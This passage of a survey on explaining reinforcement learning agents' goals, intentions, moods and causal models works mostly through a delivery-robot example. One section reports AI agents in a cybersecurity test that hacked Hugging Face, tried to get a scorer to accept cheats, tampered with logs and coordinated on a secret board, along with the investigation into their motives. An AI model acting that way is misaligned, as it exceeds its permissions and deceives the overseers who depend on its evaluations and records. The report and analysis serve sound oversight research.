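Agents pursued the coin far more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had it in a random place. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for agents to collect coins anywhere. Agents in mazes needed more variety. Those trained with cheese near the top-right corner, like the one whose cheese channels Mini and colleagues edited, kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region. *CoinRun* (2023) describes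 an agent that learned to seek the coin in the new levels without reward information from them, although it did continue training in them.

### Why one behaviour fits many rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain an agent's observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and produces a policy. Many versions assume that the agent chooses each path with a probability proportional to the exponential of the path's return, so it prefers better paths but sometimes makes mistakes.

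Even if the agent makes no mistakes, different rewards can lead to exactly the same behaviour. Doubling every reward leaves the robot's routes unchanged, and so does potential-based shaping:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential Φ assigns any number we like to each state, as long as it is 0 where the trip ends. Over a whole trip, every potential except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel out:

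new return = old return − Φ(starting state)

All actions in a state lose the same amount, so the best one stays the best. For example, we can give the middle of the short corridor a potential of 5 and every other state a potential of 0. The robot then earns 5 extra points for entering that corridor and loses them when it leaves. The two corridors are still worth 2 and 6. Nobody could discover the bonus by watching an optimal robot, however they rearranged the building.

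Armstrong and Mindermann also list adding a constant to the reward as a harmless change. That is true if all trips have the same length, but not for this robot. An extra −3 per step would raise the step penalty from 1 to 4, so the robot would cross the wet floor.

The ambiguity between breakages and shine has a different cause. The two goals lead to different routes in some buildings, but nobody has watched the robot in those buildings. An analyst can in principle remove this kind of ambiguity by observing optimal behaviour in enough different environments.

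### A robot that wants to break parcels

Observing an agent in more environments is enough to infer its goal only if the agent is good at achieving it. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption and describe an agent as a reward together with a planner, which turns the reward into a policy and contains all the agent's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy. For any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward.

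A robot with all its rewards reversed would get +1 for each step, −10 for a delivery and +20 for a broken parcel. The short corridor would be worth −2 and the long one −6. If its planner always picks the worst action, it takes the long corridor, just like the ordinary robot. The two robots would also behave the same way in every other building, so further observation could never tell them apart.

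Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't rule out the reversed robot by preferring simpler explanations, if we measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both takes hardly any extra code. Some empty explanations are shorter than the sensible one, such as a planner that ignores its reward and follows the observed policy anyway. A sensible account of a person has to separate what they want from the mistakes they make, which takes more information. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because program length depends on the programming language, and a contrived language could make any explanation short.

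Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need assumptions about the planner or the reward that we cannot get from behaviour. They were writing about human preferences, and the problem seems less severe for trained agents. We know from the training method, though not from watching the robot, that training reinforced whatever earned more reward, so it is unlikely to have produced a robot that wants breakages but never causes one.

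| Rival to "it avoids breakages" | What could rule it out |
|---|---|
| It avoids shiny floors | A test on a dry, shiny floor |
| It also gets a bonus for entering the short corridor and repays it on leaving | Nothing in the routes of an optimal robot |
| It wants breakages but always picks the worst action | Knowledge of its training, or an assumption that it is competent |
| It has no goal and follows a fixed rule | Changing what its actions do and seeing whether the rule changes |

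### Systems that would adapt

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) turned the test in the last row into a definition. They propose that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse on ice, which can step left or right. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, and the mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it steps right, and 0.3 if it steps left. Suppose we change the ice so that the mouse slips the wrong way three-quarters of the time, and give the mouse time to learn this. Stepping left is now better, and a mouse that switches to it passes the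 test.

The same approach can separate ends from means. If the researchers make getting the cheese independent of the mouse's position, the mouse should stop adapting to changes in the ice, which shows that its position matters to it only as a means. Getting the cheese leads to nothing further in this model, so the method classes it as the mouse's goal. Kenton and colleagues prove that their method identifies decisions and goals correctly under several assumptions, including that the agent responds optimally to every change and breaks ties consistently.

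Under this definition, most trained policies are not agents by themselves. The delivery robot, for example, kept carrying towels the long way round, so it did not adapt. Kenton and colleagues count the robot and its training process together as the agent, because the combination does adapt. "It goes the long way to protect parcels" then explains why training produced this route, which is what the accident investigator wanted to know.

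A weakness of the definition is that its result can depend on how the analyst sets up the model. Drying the floor changes what happens in the short corridor, and even the fixed robot responds to it. If the model includes the floor as something the robot observes, the robot is only applying an unchanged rule to a new observation. But if the analyst leaves the floor out and treats the risk of breakage as part of how the corridor works, the same robot seems to adapt its policy and counts as an agent.

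### Which results the agent intended

We can classify a system as an agent without knowing which results it acted for. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention with a counterfactual. An agent intended a result if another action would have been at least as good as the one it took, had that other action been guaranteed to produce the same result.

On a wet day, the robot takes the long corridor, which has a value of 6, instead of the short one, which has a value of 2. If we guarantee that parcels also arrive intact through the short corridor, its value rises to −2 + 10 = 8 and the robot no longer has a reason to take the long one, so it intended to deliver the parcels intact. If we instead guarantee that the short corridor also takes the robot past the reception desk, the values stay at 6 and 2, so passing the desk was a side effect. When an agent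 has several reasons and none is sufficient alone, it intends the smallest set of results that, if guaranteed for the alternative, would make the alternative as good as its choice.

This calculation uses the agent's own beliefs and values, which an observer may not know. Ward and colleagues therefore also give a behavioural version, in which the analyst fixes a result and checks whether the agent changes its policy. The two versions agree if the agent acts optimally whenever the analyst fixes a result and switches policies only when it gains by doing so.

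They apply the behavioural version to CoinRun. An agent from the original training continued to the end of the level even when the coin was directly in front of it, so they conclude that it did not intend to get the coin. An agent that had trained with coins in varied places did change its route. However, putting a coin in front of an agent makes it easy to get but does not guarantee that the agent will get it. An agent that failed to recognise the coin would also run past it.

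The method can go wrong, as in a test where the language model GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive. When the user added a sentence naming the explosive and saying they already knew how to make it, the model refused. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped translating once the user already knew how. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that the new wording made it put more weight on avoiding harm. Either way, the added sentence did more than tell the model what the user already knew. A useful control would be a prompt that named the explosive without claiming that the user knew how to make it.

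### How well a goal predicts behaviour

Instead of asking whether an agent has a goal, we can measure how much the goal helps us predict what it does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare the agent with imaginary agents that pursue the proposed goal more or less competently. For a single decision, an imaginary agent chooses action a in state s with a probability proportional to exp(β × Q(s, a)), where Q is the action's value for that goal. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more and more often. The score is:

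goal-directedness = max over β of E[ ln π_β(a | s) − ln(1/n) ]

Here π_β is the imaginary agent's policy, n is the number of available actions, and E averages over what the real agent does. For a mouse that steps towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction is also 80%, and the score is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

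We can apply this score to the robot that avoids shiny floors. Suppose the short corridor is wet and shiny on half of all days, and dry and dull on the rest. "Avoid shiny floors but otherwise save time" and the original delivery reward both predict the robot's routes perfectly, so both goals score 0.69. After the cleaner polishes the corridor, it is shiny every day but still dry on half of them, and the robot always goes the long way. The shiny-floor goal still scores 0.69, but the delivery reward drops to about 0.05. The score could not distinguish the two goals on the original days, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that such changes in conditions can give nearly identical policies very different scores.

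A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it, because the measure allows negative values of β. This is the same problem as with the reversed planner. MacDermott and colleagues point out that putting a minus sign on the score of agents that do worse than chance would fix it, but this assumes the agent is competent.

The score also depends on which goals we consider. If goals can refer to the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, since we can always say that the agent wanted to do exactly what it did. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that scoring a language model's goals in terms of the text it produces would not be very informative.

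In one of their tests, an agent had to reach any square in a target region of a grid. As they enlarged the region, the score for the true reward fell, because it became easier to reach the region by accident. But when they searched for the goal that best predicted the agent's behavior, the score stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest target squares and a goal of reaching only those squares predicted this well. Inferring the agent's goal from the best score would therefore give a narrower goal than the one it had trained on.

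### Agents with several intentions

A car may be trying to change lanes and avoid a collision at the same time. Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, outlines a doctoral project on such cases. It builds on intention-aware policy graphs, which describe an agent's observed behaviour as a network of states. Each link between two states has a probability, estimated from how often the agent took an action in the first state and ended up in the second:

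P(s′, a | s) = P(a | s) × P(s′ | s, a)

The analyst proposes possible desires, each defined as a certain action in a certain set of states, such as stopping at a stop sign. The agent's intention to fulfil a desire is the probability that it will do so from its present state, summed over all possible paths. Montese and colleagues have applied this method to data from real driving scenes. If a car brakes when another vehicle cuts in, the explanation might be that the car had a high intention to avoid collisions and that braking served it.

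The intention value depends on both the agent's choices and what its surroundings allow. Montese therefore proposes comparing it with a "potential intention", the highest value the agent could reach if it chose every action to fulfil a given desire. When the delivery robot stands at the junction on a wet day, its intention to deliver an intact parcel within two steps is 0, but its potential intention is 0.8, so it could have tried to do this but didn't. For a delivery within one step, both values are 0 because nothing the robot does could achieve it.

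High values are harder to interpret. At the junction, passing the reception desk and delivering an intact parcel both have an intention and a potential intention of 1, so the graph alone can't distinguish a goal from a side effect. Ward and colleagues' test did so by changing what the short corridor brings about.

Montese wants to use these values to work out an agent's priorities and whether its intentions are independent, help each other or conflict. The car could then explain that it had meant to change lanes safely, but prioritized safety when the other vehicle appeared. This work is still in progress, and it needs situations in which the desires conflict. If the car never has to choose between changing lanes and staying safe, an observer can't tell which it prioritizes.

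### The motive of OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI initially said the agents wanted to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, then investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that the three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They concluded instead that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's scorer worked, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

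The order of events is part of the evidence. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary of the report that the agents had a universal method of cheating within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. Putting so much effort into the scorer would be hard to explain if they had only wanted solutions.

The investigators also had the agents' messages. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret board. Such messages can reveal plans that behaviour alone would not, but the reason an agent gives for an action may not be what caused it. Records can also be false, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. The order of events is therefore probably better evidence than any single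 message.

The attribution seems fairly firm as a description of what most of the effort was for, but less so as an account of the agents' final goal. Understanding a scorer is presumably a means to another goal, such as getting a higher score, completing the assigned task, or doing whatever had earned reward in training. Any of these goals could have led to the same work on the scorer. The agents also didn't all act alike, since by noze's figures about 700 of some 1,200 took part in the attack. The discussion under the LessWrong post about the report quotes the reasoning of an agent that called another agent's activity malicious and refused to take part.

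OpenAI also set some of the limits of the investigation. It defined the period as July 7–13 and could redact the report, although METR states that, apart from the redactions noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. One LessWrong commenter criticised OpenAI for imposing very restrictive terms of access and then taking credit for an independent investigation.

METR wants AI companies to investigate the most serious incidents of this kind, including which motives drove the agents and how training and deployment produced those motives. Experiments could help answer both questions. Researchers could rerun the test in a sealed simulation and give some agents a full description of the scorer at the start. If the original agents attacked to understand the scorer, the agents given the description should attack much less often. To find out whether the agents wanted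 a high score or a completed task, researchers could tell some that nobody would score the test and see whether they still tried to cheat.

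## Motivations and dispositions that change the goal

The same agent can pursue different goals at different times. The hospital robot crosses the wet corridor only when a medicine is nearly due, so a full explanation of its route must include its disposition, the temporary urgent mode that changes its goal.

### When "it was in a hurry" is true

Let's give the delivery robot an adjustable weight w on time, so that each step costs it w points instead of 1. On a wet day:

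Q(short) = −2w + 8 − 4 = 4 − 2w

Q(long) = −4w + 10 = 10 − 4w

At w = 1 these are 2 and 6, as before. They are equal at w = 3, and above that the robot takes the short corridor. At w = 4, it crosses the wet floor because −4 is more than −6. To test whether it crossed because it was in a hurry, an engineer can set w back to 1, leave the floor wet, and see whether the robot goes the long way. It does, so the explanation is correct.

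The same explanation would be wrong on a dry day, because Q(short) would then be 10 − 2w. That is greater than 10 − 4w for any positive weight w, so the robot would have taken the short corridor even if it were not in a hurry.

Describing the robot as "in a hurry" is only figurative if nothing in the robot corresponds to w. A robot trained with a fixed penalty of 4 per step would take the same route on wet days, but it would have no temporary condition that anyone could change. A disposition is a real variable if it can change while the agent is in use, and if changing it alone can change what the agent does.

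Changing w by hand gets harder when one decision leads to another. At w = 1, the robot beside the lift learns that the parcel arrives intact after 4 steps by lift, or after 5 if it walks by the long corridor. If an engineer then sets w to 7, these stored values give 10 − 28 = −18 for the lift and 10 − 35 = −25 for walking, so the robot takes the lift. But the best choice at w = 7 is to walk by the short corridor, which is worth 4 − 21 = −17. The robot therefore needs values learned for the new weight, because reweighting the old ones is not enough.

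### Curiosity and drives

Some dispositions come from the reward. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, distinguish two types. Extrinsic reward depends on something in the world, such as food or a delivered parcel. Intrinsic reward depends on the agent's own history and its model of the world, so it can arise anywhere. One intrinsic bonus rewards the agent for going where it hasn't been recently:

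recency = 1 − 1/(steps since the last visit)

Other bonuses reward observations that differ from everything the agent has seen, or experiences that greatly change its model of the world. Researchers often call the first kind novelty bonuses and the second kind curiosity bonuses.

Suppose the robot gets a bonus of 10 × recency for entering a corridor. It last visited the long corridor 2 steps ago and the short one 20 steps ago, so the bonuses are 5 and 9.5. These bring the long corridor's value to 11 and the short one's to 11.5, so the robot takes the short corridor and crosses the wet floor out of "curiosity". If the robot adds the bonus when it chooses, we can test whether curiosity caused the choice by removing the bonus. If the designers added the bonus to the reward during training, the stored Q-values already include it, and removing it changes nothing until the robot learns new Q-values.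 In that case, curiosity explains how training shaped the robot, but it isn't a condition the robot is in now.

Extrinsic reward can also depend on the agent's internal condition. In the homeostatic systems that Moerland and colleagues describe, a drive is the distance between an internal variable and its desired level, and the agent earns reward for reducing it. If the robot earned 0.1 points for every percentage point it recharged, a full recharge would be worth 8 points at 20% battery and 0.5 at 95%. If it had time for only one job and a delivery was worth 6 points, it would charge at 20% and deliver at 95%. We could then easily test the explanation "It went to the charger because its battery was low" by changing the battery reading.

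### Switching between objectives and sub-goals

Reward decomposition adds its components in fixed proportions, whereas a multi-objective agent keeps a vector of Q-values, one for each objective, and can weight them differently on each trip. On a wet day, the vectors for time, delivery and breakage are (−2, 8, −4) for the short corridor and (−4, 10, 0) for the long one. The short corridor is better on time and the long one is better on delivery and breakage, so the choice depends on the weights. On a dry day, the short corridor's vector is (−2, 10, 0), which is at least as good as the long corridor's on all three objectives, and no positive weights could favour the long corridor.

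An agent can also change the weights itself. Dazeley and colleagues describe Q-steering, an algorithm by Vamplew and others that lets an agent switch between conflicting objectives. While the agent pursues one objective, the pressure to switch to another often builds until the agent switches.

In a simple version for the delivery robot, w would start at 1, rise by 0.5 after every trip through the long corridor, and return to 1 after a short trip. On five wet days in a row the robot would take the long corridor, and on the sixth, with w at 3.5, it would take the short one. The floor and the parcel would be the same as on the fifth day, so no saliency map or counterfactual observation could explain the change. An explanation would have to cite w, or the five slow trips that raised it.

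Hierarchical agents switch goals in another way. An upper level selects a sub-goal, such as "reach the charger", and a lower level picks the actions to reach it. The sub-goal explains why a robot turned left, but to explain why it was going to the charger, we have to look at what the upper level responded to, such as the battery. Dazeley and colleagues cite a 2019 system by Beyret and others that explains a robot's action relative to its sub-goal, and they suggest extending it to explain the choice of sub-goal too.

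### Safety critics that override the task

Some agents have a separate safety system that can overrule the task policy. *xSRL* (Shefin, Le et al., 2025) explains such agents with two critics. One estimates future task reward, and the other estimates the risk of future safety violations, such as collisions. If the task policy picks an action whose estimated risk is above a threshold, a "shield" replaces that action with one from a safety policy.

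If a breakage counts as 1, the short corridor has a risk of 0.2. With a threshold of 0.1, the shield would send even the hurried robot the long way, and with a threshold of 0.3 it would let the robot take the short corridor. The threshold is therefore a cause of the route. But researchers can also attach the risk critic to an agent without a shield. People can then use the risk value to see how dangerous an action is, but the value has no influence on the agent's choice.

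xSRL presents its explanation as a graph, in which each node is a group of similar states and each arrow is an action. It labels an arrow a "safety decision" if the safety policy picked most of the actions in that group, and otherwise a "task decision". This label identifies the policy that chose, which is not always the reason. At w = 1, the delivery robot avoids the wet corridor because of the breakage penalty in its ordinary reward. The shield never has to act, so the label would be "task decision", although the risk of breakage determined the route.

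In Shefin and colleagues' main results, from a simulated navigation task with obstacles, the graph predicted 63.4% of an ordinary agent's actions but only 32–34% for three agents with safety methods. The paper's introduction gives the error in the risk estimates as below 33.5%, but the detailed results range from 33.2% to 62.8%. For one shielded agent, the graph identified the right policy 94.7% of the time, but always guessing the task policy would also have been right most of the time, because that policy took most of the agent's actions.

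They also tested the explanations on 270 people, with 30 for each combination of three explanations and three safety methods. Participants watched agents under an attack that forced harmful actions in risky states. They had to say what the agent would do, why, and whether it would reach its goal safely, and then which of two agents was safer:

| Explanation | Correct about unprotected agents | Correct about protected agents | Picked the safer agent |
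|---|---|---|---|
| Task and risk values at single moments | 48% | 69% | 70% |
| Graph without those values | 60% | 74% | 84% |
| xSRL, which combines both | 60% | 77% | 81% |

The graph seems to help, but there is little evidence that adding the risk values and labels helps further. The gain from 74% to 77% is about ten more correct answers out of 270, which could easily be due to chance. One of the figures must be wrong, because the plain graph's separate results for the three protected agents (80%, 40.2% and 73.3%) average 64.5%, not the reported 73.7%. The first two columns combine all three questions, so they don't show whether the labels helped people answer "why".

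### Moods and emotions

Barros, Tanevska and colleagues (2020), in *Moody Learners*, gave a mood to agents that play Chef's Hat, a card game in which four players race to get rid of their cards. They use Cruz and colleagues' formula to turn the Q-value of each allowed move into a chance of success, then add up the results to get the agent's "confidence". From this they calculate a pleasure value (half the confidence) and an arousal value. A win sets pleasure to 1 and a loss sets it to 0. A small network keeps a changing summary of recent values, and its average is the mood.

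During a game, pleasure and arousal both come from one number, the agent's estimate of its prospects. Over ten games, this raw confidence fluctuated too much to show a trend, but its smoothed version, the mood, showed when each agent was doing well.

But the mood has no effect on which card the agent plays. Dazeley and colleagues wrote that the mood directly informs the agent's behaviour, but Barros and colleagues leave using it that way to future work. The agent would play the same cards without the mood, so "it played that card because it was in a bad mood" would be false.

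Each agent also estimates its opponent's mood by guessing the hidden cards 100 times and judging the opponent's move by its own Q-values. These estimates matched the opponent's own mood well when both agents used the same learning algorithm (correlations of 0.84 to 0.92), but hardly at all when they didn't (0.08 to 0.24). The estimate is closer to the mood the agent itself would have had in the opponent's place. For example, an agent that values early moves can miss the importance of an opponent's winning last move.

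*A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion* (2018) derives emotions from prediction errors instead. Joy is a positive temporal difference error, and distress is a negative one. On the last step of the wet corridor, the delivery robot expects 3 points. If the parcel survives, the error is 9 − 3 = +6, and if it breaks, the error is −21 − 3 = −24. Since 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 24 = 0, joy and distress cancel out on average once the robot has learned the risk. In the long corridor, the robot would feel no joy on delivering a parcel, because it fully expected to deliver it.

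Unlike the card players' moods, these errors change behaviour, because the agent learns from them. With a learning rate of 0.1, one breakage lowers the estimate from 3 to 0.6. That drop could help explain the robot's later trips, but not the trip on which the parcel broke. In this theory, hope and fear are anticipated errors, so an agent needs a model to predict what comes next before it can have them. The basic delivery robot has no such model, so it can't fear a breakage in this sense.

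An obvious objection is that emotion words suggest more than the variable contains. Moerland and colleagues found "fear" used for pain from collisions, the worst Q-value an agent had ever had in a state, and an anticipated negative error. In one system they describe, the discount factor is 1 minus fear. The delivery robot crosses the wet floor if its discount factor is below about 0.72, so a fear of 0.3, which lowers the factor to 0.7, would send it into the riskier corridor once its values had adjusted. A nurse who heard that the robot was afraid would expect it to avoid that corridor.

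Emotion words fit some other systems rather well. Moerland and colleagues describe robots that switch to a different behaviour when their "frustration" gets high, so "it turned round because it was frustrated" is a causal claim that we can test. *Approaching realism in social dilemmas* likewise reports, in its summary of earlier work, that artificial mood made learning agents behave more cooperatively. A team led by Williams trained two internal nodes to improve a robot's navigation and named them only afterwards. The node they called "happy" responded to progress and control and made the robot speed up, while the one they called "fear" responded to pain and novelty and slowed it down.

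So the objection is more about whether people who hear an emotion word predict the agent correctly than about emotion words in general. Moerland and colleagues report questionnaires in which people found emotional agents more convincing or pleasant, but those ratings don't measure how well people predict the agents. "In a hurry" works reasonably well for a robot with a high w, though people might also expect it to drive faster, which a high w doesn't make it do.

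### Unforeseen events and other people's expectations

As of 2021, Dazeley and colleagues knew of no reinforcement learning method that explained an agent's response to unexpected events. Training an agent to withstand such events isn't enough to explain its response, because these training methods rarely predict the next state, so there is usually nothing to compare the event with. The closest work was in planning, where a method by Molineaux and others learned a model of events and worked backwards from anomalies to the events that could have caused them.

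Some of the later methods provide part of this explanation. Singh and colleagues' pictures show the kitchen the agent expected, so a person can find what changed. Triantafyllou and colleagues' scores identify the steps where chance mattered, and comparing xSRL's graphs with and without an attack shows what the attack did. But these methods don't trace an event through the agent's disposition to its next action.

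We can give such an explanation for a delivery robot that doubles the weight it gives to breakage after a wheel slip. At w = 4, the short corridor is worth 8 − 8 − 4 = −4 before the slip and 8 − 8 − 8 = −8 afterwards, while the long one stays at −6. The robot therefore takes the long corridor on its next trip, even though it is still in a hurry. We can check the explanation by replaying the day without the slip, and again with the slip but without the change of weight. The robot should take the short corridor both times.

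On expectations, Dazeley and colleagues point to work by Kampik and others on agents that give up some of their own benefit for others and explain why. They also mention learning robots that avoid pedestrians and crowds. Such a robot may behave as people expect without holding any information about their expectations. For example, if designers penalise a hospital robot for blocking doctors, it will learn to stop when one rushes past. If the doctors then asked robots to keep left instead, this robot would go on stopping until it had trained with a new penalty, whereas a robot that acts on a stored model of what staff expect could change as soon as someone updated the model. "It stopped because the doctors expect it to" is a fair explanation of the behaviour of the robot with the stored model, but for the penalised robot it describes only why the designers chose the penalty.

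## Causal models learned from the agent's behaviour

We wrote the robot's causal model ourselves, so we could check whether hurry or a stored expectation caused its behaviour. Analysts of a real agent don't start with such a model, so researchers try to build one from records of the agent's play. Their methods differ mainly in how much of the model people still have to supply.

### People draw the graph

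Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning through a Causal Lens*, have a person choose the variables and draw the arrows between them. Regression then supplies the equations. The result is an action influence model, a structural causal model in which every arrow carries the name of the action that activates it. The model has a separate equation for each variable X and each action A that affects it:

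X after action A = F_X,A(variables with an arrow to X labelled A)

For the delivery robot, "broken" would have one equation for the short corridor, where it depends on whether the floor is wet, and another for the long corridor, where it doesn't.

Their main example is an agent that plays a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build a base and an army. The graph has nine variables and four actions:

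| Action | Causes | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build supply depot | Workers | Supply depots |
| Build barracks | Workers | Barracks |
| Train offensive unit | Supply depots, barracks | Number of own units |
| Attack | Number, health and location of own units, enemy location | Destroyed units, destroyed buildings |

The last two effects have no outgoing arrows, and the definition treats such variables as the rewards. While the agent trains, the system stores each step and fits only the equations for the action the agent took. When the agent builds a depot, for example, the system updates the equation that predicts the number of depots from the number of workers.

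To explain an action, the system follows the arrows from that action to the rewards. A complete explanation lists the first variable the action changes, every variable further along the path, and the rewards, all with their current values. A minimally complete explanation keeps only the first variable, the variables just before the rewards, and the rewards.

Suppose the agent builds a supply depot and a user asks, "Why not build barracks?" The system answers in five steps:

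1. It reads the current state: 12 workers, 1 supply depot, 2 barracks, 22 units, 10 destroyed units and 7 destroyed buildings.
2. It follows the path from the actual action, which runs from depots to units to destroyed units and buildings.
3. It follows the path from the foil, which runs from barracks to units to destroyed units and buildings.
4. It constructs a counterfactual state in which building barracks would have been the right choice. In the published example, this state has 3 depots and is otherwise the same.
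5. It picks out the difference, 1 depot against 3, and puts it into a sentence template together with the rewards.

The user reads that building a supply depot is more desirable because it gives the agent more depots, and that the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

The fourth step doesn't quite match the definition, under which the system keeps the causes of the foil at their current values and simulates its effects. Building barracks has no effect on depots, so the 3 can't come from that simulation. Perhaps 3 is the number of depots the equation predicts for an agent with 12 workers. If so, the explanation means roughly that the agent has fewer depots than it usually has at this stage.

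The team's method for predicting the agent's next action works in just this way. It uses every equation to predict a variable's next value, finds the variable with the largest gap between prediction and current value, and predicts the action that would close that gap. The assumption is that the agent will do whatever has the biggest impact. (Variables with larger units will tend to win unless somebody rescales them.) Three types of regression gave these accuracies:

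| Environment | Linear regression | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | 94.7% | 91.8% | 91.4% |
| Cart Pole | 83.8% | 81.6% | 86.0% |
| Mountain Car | 69.7% | 57.8% | 69.6% |
| Taxi | 68.2% | 74.2% | 67.9% |
| Lunar Lander | 68.4% | 63.7% | 72.1% |
| BipedalWalker | 56.9% | 56.4% | 56.7% |

The method did worst on BipedalWalker because it needs a separate equation for every action, and BipedalWalker's actions are continuous. The StarCraft result may be less impressive than it looks because the comparison lacks a simple baseline, such as always guessing the agent's most common action. An agent that attacks most of the time would be easy to predict without a causal model.

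### The study of 120 people

Madumal and colleagues divided 120 people into four groups of 30 and showed them five clips of the StarCraft agent. All but the control group could ask why the agent did or didn't take an action. Participants then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action. They got 2 points for a correct prediction, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong one.

| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 | p against no explanation | p against relevant variables |
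|---|---|---|---|
| Action influence model | 10.90 | 0.006 | 0.034 |
| Action influence model with more detailed actions | 10.20 | 0.097 | 0.316 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 | 0.930 | – |
| None | 8.53 | – | 0.930 |

(These p-values come from the comparison table in the paper, whose text swaps 0.006 and 0.034.) The "relevant variables" explanations used a template by Khan and colleagues that names a variable the action is likely to increase.

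Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so the control group did only slightly better. People with the action influence model got about 5.5 of the eight predictions right, and people without explanations got 4.2. Adding detail to the graph didn't help, and may have hurt, although the two versions didn't differ significantly.

Participants also rated the causal explanations as more complete, more satisfying and more sufficient in detail than the relevant-variable ones, but the difference in how easy they were to understand was not significant. None of the four measures of trust showed a significant effect. The researchers suggest that trust may need longer interaction, or that their agent "is simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player", in which case participants were right not to trust it more.

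It is less clear whether the participants learned about the agent or about the game. They rated their experience of StarCraft II at only 2 out of 5 on average, and an explanation that links depots to units to destroyed buildings also teaches the rules. Anyone who knows the rules can make decent guesses about a competent player, so the explanations may have helped by teaching the game. People with more experience didn't score higher, which counts somewhat against this, but the study's version of the game differed from the standard one, so their experience may not have carried over. A further group shown the same graph as a description of the game, with no mention of the agent, would have helped to separate the two possibilities.

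### Adding the policy and its next actions

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), by the same team, addresses a related problem. The equations of an action influence model describe the environment, not the policy, so the model's explanations cover why an action would be a good idea but not why the agent chose it.

They solve this by training a surrogate, a decision tree that learns from recorded states and actions to imitate the agent's choices. They limit the tree to one leaf per action to keep it readable. Interpretable surrogates are a common way to explain a policy. Saulières counts 34 works that use them, 17 with decision trees.

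When a user asks about an action, the system finds the variables the tree tests on the way to that action and keeps only those that are also on the action's path in the causal graph. In one StarCraft example, the tree selects building a supply depot because the agent has 4 units and 1 barracks. The number of barracks is not on the causal path from supply depots to destroyed buildings, so the final explanation mentions only the 4 units and the goal.

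This filter can remove the true reason for an action. For example, a delivery robot might learn to take the long corridor whenever the lobby lights are on. A decision tree fitted to its trips would correctly test whether the lights are on. But the lights don't affect parcels, so they lie on no causal path to the reward, and the filter would delete the one variable that reveals the robot's mistake.

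The "distal" part of the explanation is a later action that the present one makes possible. The team collected 240 explanations that 30 people wrote about StarCraft agents. References to time, typically to what the agent would do later, were the third most common element, after actions and features. One person wrote that the agent wanted barracks so that it could train soldiers. Psychologists call this pattern an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C.

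A recurrent neural network, which processes sequences, learns from the agent's records to predict the later, or distal, action. In a study with 90 people and three scenarios, the team reports better outcomes with distal explanations than with two baselines. A distal action is also easier to check than a motive, because people can wait and see whether the agent takes it.

### Learning the arrows

Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, no longer need anyone to draw the graph, although people still have to list the variables. The system takes each current variable u, which may be part of the state or of the action, and each variable v one step later, and applies this rule:

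draw an arrow from u to v if v still depends on u once all the other current variables are known

The arrows point forward in time, because the next state can't affect the current one. The three researchers proved that the rule gives a sound graph if the later variables are independent of each other given the current ones.

The rule only works on varied data. If the delivery robot always took the long corridor on wet days and the short one on dry days, knowing the route would add nothing to knowing whether the floor was wet, and the test would detect no effect from the choice of corridor. Yu and colleagues therefore added noise to a trained Lunar Lander agent's policy when they recorded its behaviour. Two features that always match cause the same problem. If the lobby lights were on exactly when the floor was wet, knowing one would add nothing to knowing the other, and the test could miss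 the arrow from the floor to breakages.

A throttle has infinitely many settings, so the system can't learn an equation for each. It uses one network per variable instead, and gives each of the variable's causes a weight that depends on the action:

weight of cause i = exp(kᵢ · q) / (1 + Σ exp(kⱼ · q))

Here kᵢ is a learned list of numbers for cause i, and the network computes q from the action. The sum is over all causes in the state, and the 1 represents the action's own contribution. A cause counts under a given action if its weight is above a threshold. To explain a decision, the system simulates several steps with the model and the agent's policy, joins the graphs for those steps, and shows every path to the rewards the user asked about.

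In a test environment with known causes and misleading correlations, this method identified 99.3% of the dependencies correctly. Splitting the data by action and testing each part separately achieved 97.0%, and using the weights without any independence tests achieved 90.0%.

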